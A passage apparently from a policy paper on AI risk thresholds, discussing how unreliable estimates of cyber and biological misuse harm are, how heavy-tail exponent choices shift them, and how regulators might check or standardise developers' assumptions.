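Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of risk estimates as the main argument against risk thresholds. Estimates are unreliable because there have been few incidents, and because companies know their own models while governments know more about attackers. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that their cyber calculation relies on their own assumptions, including uncited guesses about how much each form of restricted access would help.

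A rough estimate can be enough to make a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Anterola and colleagues repeated their calculation with total cybercrime losses ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Unrestricted public access exceeded the $1 billion benchmark throughout that range. For access restricted to vetted users, the result became uncertain near the top of the range, so a regulator would need better data before relying on it. Most questions about biological misuse probably also require better data, because expected deaths vary so much with the assumed tail.

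Companies may also choose assumptions that favour them, and with a heavy tail that choice can change the estimate greatly. Among attacks that kill at least 50 people, the estimated share that kill at least 5,000 falls about twentyfold if the exponent is 1.4 instead of 0.74, and each value has published support from some older kind of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors, each of whom would judge only one step of an attack and so have less influence over the total. Regulators could also prescribe the exponents and caps themselves. The figures would still be uncertain, but they would be the same for every developer, so none could pass by choosing a lighter tail.
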